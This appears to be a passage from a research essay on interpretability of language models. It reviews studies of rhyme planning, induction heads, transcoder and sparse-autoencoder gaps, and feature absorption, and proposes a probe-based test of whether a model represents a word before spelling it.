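Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They applied criteria much like Hanna and Ameisen's and found no planning. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine only at the last token. So two models can both complete the same line with a suitable rhyme even if only one chose the word in advance.

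The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma after the name of a list because it would later need a "1" to sort by the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) dispute how rare planning is in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in the model's activity between first lines ending in one and first lines ending in the other. Adding this difference to the activity at the end of a first line changed the rhyme of the second line in all the models. They then removed the last word of each second line and had the model finish it without seeing the first line. The model still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance,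 so the earlier words in the second line must have helped to set up the rhyme.

The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering during their test, so the steering could supply the rhyme whatever words the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the line itself, which makes even slight preparation detectable. But they steered towards a rhyme family such as "-ight", which includes "night", "light" and many other words, so their couplet results don't show that a model had chosen a particular word.

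### Where other models keep the rhyme

The line break is a better place to test for planning than the last word of the first line, because the line break has no sound of its own. If researchers alter the last word and the model's rhyme changes, the model may just be using that word when it needs a rhyme, without having planned ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both positions in 14 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first token of the next line. They then replaced the activity at one position, in all layers, with activity from a line with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme.

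| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. In the other models, the information the probe found made almost no difference to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3 27B and in Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

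Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the "rabbit" experiment more closely, using open transcoders and four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions again worked at a single position, but it was almost always the last token before the rhyme. Interventions at the line break made the injected word the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. When Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break, which does not require a transcoder, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

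Jacopin sees this as limiting how widely the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. Model size can't be the whole reason, since the line break also had no effect in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### Two routes for copying

Experiments on copying provide clearer evidence that models can handle words as units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of attention head that repeat earlier text. Token-level heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept-level heads attend to the end of the next word, where the model has usually combined the word's tokens, and copy the whole word.

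They identified the concept-level heads with words such as "waxwing", which Llama-2 7B receives as "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contained a series of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same series again, followed by "w". In the second prompt, they replaced the first half with other tokens, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. They took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt, patched it into the second, and measured whether "ax" became more probable after the "w".

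At the patched token, the model is about to write "w". We wouldn't expect a head that only copies the next token to carry information about "ax". Some heads did raise the probability of "ax", and their effect was at least three times the largest effect any head had on the second of two random tokens. The heads seem to copy words, not just longer runs of tokens.

To separate the two routes, Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest heads of each kind with their averages. The model then had to work through lists of ten items. The results for Llama-2 7B were:

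| Task | Token-level heads removed | Concept-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | gets worse |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |

Each kind of head is necessary for a task that doesn't need the other, but either kind can copy ordinary words. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models tested behaved similarly, but the result was less clear in Pythia. Without 32 of its token-level heads, Llama-2 7B paraphrased sentences that it should have copied. Llama-3 8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form.

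The concept-level heads carry meaning that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them in while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the two kinds of head to separate meaning from form within the same activations. Sums such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" were correct 80% of the time when they used the part of the activations that concept-level heads read, compared with 47% for the full activations. The part that token-level heads read supports sums about form, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing".

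GPT-2's letter mover heads resemble the token-level route, since they copy one letter at a time. The concept-level route can't copy "BOMB" from the list of words, because the list doesn't contain it.

### What might decide the route

One hypothesis is that models represent a whole word early when the context's meaning points to it. A carrot suggests a rabbit, financial records suggest an accountant, and a Spanish word suggests its translation. But "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" has nothing to do with bombs, so only the initials point to "bomb", and an instruction to join them adds no clue to the word's meaning. No study seems to have tested this hypothesis for spelling. A clue from meaning also can't be enough on its own, because Gemma-2 2B received the same carrot prompt as Claude and apparently chose its rhyme only at the end.

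The task may also matter because a model that has to write "an" or "like a" first benefits from knowing which word comes next. A model that writes "BOMB" immediately has no earlier words to prepare, so it would gain little from choosing the word in advance.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could put a sentence about explosives before the list of words, which adds meaning without requiring the model to plan. If whole-word features appeared only with this sentence, that would favour the first explanation. They could also ask the model to name the category before the word, so that it must write "animal" before "CAT" and "fruit" before "FIG". With enough different words, the separate effects of letters could not select the right category, so the model would have to identify the word first. If whole-word features appeared only in this test, that would favour the second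 explanation.

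## Does a missing word feature show that the model lacks the word?

Both experiments would depend on researchers detecting a whole-word feature if one exists, as the "BOMB" result does. Claude 3.5 Haiku knows the word "bomb", so the missing feature can show at most that nothing in the model represented the whole word just before the model wrote it.

The value of a blank result is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that the model represents the word in advance, and let s be the share of such representations that the method finds. If the method never reports a feature that isn't there, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

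p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If the probability that the model represents a word is initially 50%, failing to find a feature for that word lowers it to 9% when the search method finds nine in ten representations, but only to 33% when the method finds half of them.

Nobody has measured s for words, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of their poems. For these words, s is about a half if the model always plans and higher if it doesn't. They also estimate that attribution graphs give them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they try. This shows how selective the published cases are, though it isn't a detection rate, because a graph can be unsatisfying for many reasons. They describe the published cases as successes and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They offer the cases as existence proofs,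 which fits "BOMB" badly because part of that finding is that something does not exist.

### Ways to lose a word

A word feature may be missing because the transcoder never learned it. Ameisen and colleagues say that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, probably including some for a word as common as "bomb", but these may cover only particular uses. In one check, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only features that each responded to some of them, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Features for "bomb" might similarly cover news reports but not lists of initials.

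If the transcoder misses the word, whatever the MLPs computed about it ends up in error nodes. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, and the other 61% traces back to the prompt. Unusual text makes this worse. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The problem is probably milder for "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", which consists of ordinary words in a strange order.

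Pruning removes features with little influence, so it is unlikely to remove a single strong "bomb" feature. But if the "during" result is typical, the word might be represented by ten narrow features, each with only a little influence, and pruning could remove all ten. A looser threshold would keep more of them.

Grouping features by hand can hide a word even when its feature survives pruning. A feature that promotes "bomb" most strongly and "bond" next would fit the label "say BO_", and a reader of the simplified diagram would not know that the feature was nearly a whole-word feature.

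The graph also depends on which token it explains. If a "bomb" feature affected only what the model writes after "BOMB", such as a warning, it would have no path to the "BOMB" logit and wouldn't appear in the graph. Researchers could look for it by tracing back from the concept instead of the token, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls concept-targeted attribution.

The most serious gap is frozen attention, because the graphs don't show why the model attends to a particular word. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the B next to 1945 but leaves out how the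 model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

A model could, for instance, predict "bomb" from the first three initials and use that prediction to direct an attention head to "Block". The graph would miss that effect. This seems a less likely explanation for the missing feature, because a "bomb" feature would probably also raise the logit of "bomb" directly, and the graph includes such effects.

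### The S that went missing from "short"

A learned feature can also fail to activate when it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this with first-letter features in sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a model's activity at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output.

In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S but inactive on " short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature points only slightly in the direction that a probe uses to detect "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it is about five times as active, so it supplies roughly the same amount of S information. They call this pattern "feature absorption".

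The sparsity penalty causes this. In the cross-layer transcoder's version, each clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, so an S feature and a "short" feature together would add about 2λ. If the "short" feature includes the S direction, it can represent both the word and its first letter while adding only about λ. The reconstruction is just as good because every "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one of them occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature didn't activate whenever the specific one was present.

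They also checked that Gemma uses the absorbed information. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed the active features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature weakened the answer "S" far more than removing any other. When they repeated the experiment but left the S direction in place, removing only the rest of the "short" feature, the effect disappeared.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, reports that absorption is often partial, with the general feature weakly active and more specific features making up the difference. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders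 for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses the first-letter test, applying it to a new design and extending it to families of concepts.

The "DAG" graph has no "starts with D" feature on "Digital", but the 18-layer model very likely still represents the first letter there, because linear probes recovered first letters at the word's own position in all 16 models that Acharya and colleagues tested. The feature may be missing because of absorption, with the "digital" features already including the letter information. It may also be missing because the transcoder only has to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, and the embedding already contains much of the letter information.

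For "BOMB", absorption is mostly evidence against a hidden word feature, because it suppresses general features in favour of specific ones. If a "say BOMB" feature had been active, the penalty would have encouraged it to replace the features for separate letters. The graph has the letter features and no word feature, which makes a hidden "say BOMB" feature somewhat less likely. However, a feature for the word's *meaning* could be inactive wherever narrower features, such as one for weapons with abbreviated names, represent that meaning instead.

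### Results that agree by construction

Positive findings need care too, because some effects of an intervention will match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues point out that constrained patching guarantees this for direct effects on features before the last patched layer. Later effects can contradict the graph, because mechanisms it missed may outweigh a predicted effect, or an indirect path in it may not exist in the model. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results.

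Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether a replacement model works the way the original does. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. To measure it, they made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the two responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the original model's response. The mismatch grew from layer to layer, more in the size of the response than in its direction.

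In the "DAG" graph, the word features are mostly in layer 1 and "say D_" is in layer 11, so the paths between them cross many layers. The experiment with "Group" is still good evidence, because it changed the answer in roughly the way the graph implies. Nobody has reported suppressing the letter features in the "BOMB" graph, so its positive claim, that separate letters select the word, is about as uncertain as its negative one.

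### Tracing attention

An attention score is the product of a query from the last position and a key from an earlier one. Both vectors are mostly sums of feature outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest splitting the score into contributions from pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_s Σ_t a_s · a_t · w(s, t)

Here a_s is the activity of feature s at the last position, a_t is the activity of feature t at the earlier word, and w(s, t) measures how much that pair increases or decreases the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues published an attention-tracing method for the same problem later in 2025.

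The drawback is the number of pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 features are active at a typical position, so one head has about 55,000 pairs for each earlier position. Several heads may also contribute to the same function, in which case the pairs for any single head would explain only part of it.

For "DAG", the pairs could show whether the features for an N at the start of an acronym direct a head to "Digital", as Ameisen and colleagues' hypothesis about "National" suggests. For "BOMB", they could reveal a whole-word feature that acts only by influencing where heads attend.

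### Reading the neurons instead

Another way to avoid the transcoder's gaps is to study the network's neurons directly. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that these neurons are the network's natural building blocks. It argues that the field misread the early examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret.

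*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion about language models. It examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. Researchers could just as easily overlook a neuron that promotes "bomb" if they searched only for neurons that respond to the word.

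Neurons would be most useful for checking whether the model itself joins D and A. The sparsity penalty may have created the "say DA_" feature, but no such penalty shaped the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski match transcoder features to neurons by comparing their input weights. If an open model had a similar pair feature, researchers could find the closest neuron, then remove the D and the A in turn to see whether the neuron needs both. If it did, that would be much better evidence than the feature that the model joins the two letters.

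A missing "bomb" neuron would be no more conclusive than a missing feature. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A word could also be spread across many neurons, and large models have more neurons to check. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, although the share it needed was lower (21.5%, compared with 37.9%).

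Trained probes may be better than neurons for detecting a word. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Better groups and a known answer

Automated grouping could reduce the risk that a label hides a word. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature of a graph on a few extra prompts and group features by how they respond. One is a "say capital" feature, though it might seem to represent the word "is" because it is most active on that word in the Dallas prompt. On other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". A similar test for "BOMB" would run the "say BO_" features on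 a few sentences that contain "bomb", "bond" and "bombard" to find out what they promote.

Birardi and Paulo tested their feature groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another, without freezing attention. When the target was Texas, their groups made Gemma-2 2B switch to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. Groups made by people worked for 38, and random features worked for none. Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most 6, so the grouping seems to matter. Their method succeeded 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, but only 18.9% of the time when the task was to name the painter of a picture. The method can only group features that are already in the graph.

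Researchers can see what a transcoder misses by testing it on a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* ran this test on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the continuation should be above 11. An earlier study had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with the cutoff depending on the year in the prompt.

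Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder has about 590,000 features. Many of the influential ones were clearly relevant, but they gave a less tidy picture than the neurons did. The most influential feature for "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only when the starting year was exactly 11. One of the more influential features favoured small numbers. Goodfire acknowledges that selecting features with a single prompt may explain part of the untidiness.

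If the same happens with spelling, a transcoder could replace one general mechanism for joining letters with many features for particular pairs, or miss the mechanism altogether. As a stricter check, researchers could build two versions of a small model by hand, one that joins letters and one that only adds their effects. If the graphs for the two versions looked alike, the "DAG" and "BOMB" graphs could not show whether the language model joins letters or only adds their effects.

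### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would detect a signal for the word inside the model before the model writes it, then alter that signal and see whether the output changes. The detection method needs to respond to the word and not to its letters.

Meaning can provide one. Researchers could train a linear probe on ordinary sentences to distinguish animals from other things at the word's own position. They would then apply it, without retraining, to the last position of prompts that ask for initials. The target words would come in sets of four:

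| | A word for A, a word for T | A word for O, a word for G |
|---|---|---|
| A word for C | CAT | COG |
| A word for H | HAT | HOG |

The lists would reuse the same words. If "Copper Arrow Table" spells "CAT", then "Copper Orange Garden" spells "COG". For each set, the researchers would calculate

score(CAT) + score(HOG) − score(COG) − score(HAT)

If the last position holds only separate letters, their contributions to the probe's score cancel to 0, by the same arithmetic as the parallelogram constraint. The meanings of the listed words cancel too, so the calculation needs no correction like the word-only floor that Acharya and colleagues used. A clearly positive average over many sets, such as BAT, PIG, BIG and PAT, would mean the model had combined the letters into something that reflects the word's meaning.

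Other nonlinear effects could move the result slightly away from 0. The researchers could measure how far by repeating the calculation with probes for arbitrary categories of words. They would also need to run the animal probe where the word is certainly present, for instance just after the model has read "c", "a" and "t" as adjacent tokens. The probe's success rate there would estimate s, the missing number in the calculation for a blank result.

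The second half of the test would check whether the model uses the signal. Researchers could use ordinary text to calculate the direction that separates reading "cat" from reading other words, then subtract from it anything that letter probes can read. They would remove this direction from the last position, let the rest of the model run normally with attention unfrozen, and measure the logit of "cat" relative to "cot" and "hat". As a control, they would remove a random direction of the same size. Removal is a better test than adding a signal for "hog", because a model might respond to a strong artificial signal even if it normally has no such signal.

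If the logit of "cat" fell clearly more than in the control, the model would have represented the word in advance and used it. If the probe found the word but removing it changed nothing, the word might be a by-product, or the letters might have been enough without it. In Hanna and Ameisen's story prompts, probes could similarly predict the coming animal, but patching rarely changed it. If the probe found nothing in the spelling prompts but worked where the word was certainly present, the absence would be good evidence that the model lacks the word, at least at that position and in a form that a linear probe can read.

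The test needs no transcoder, so outside researchers could run it on any open model that writes such words as single tokens. Anthropic may be less likely to run it, because the team that made the two graphs has moved away from trying to fully decompose models and towards present-day safety problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).
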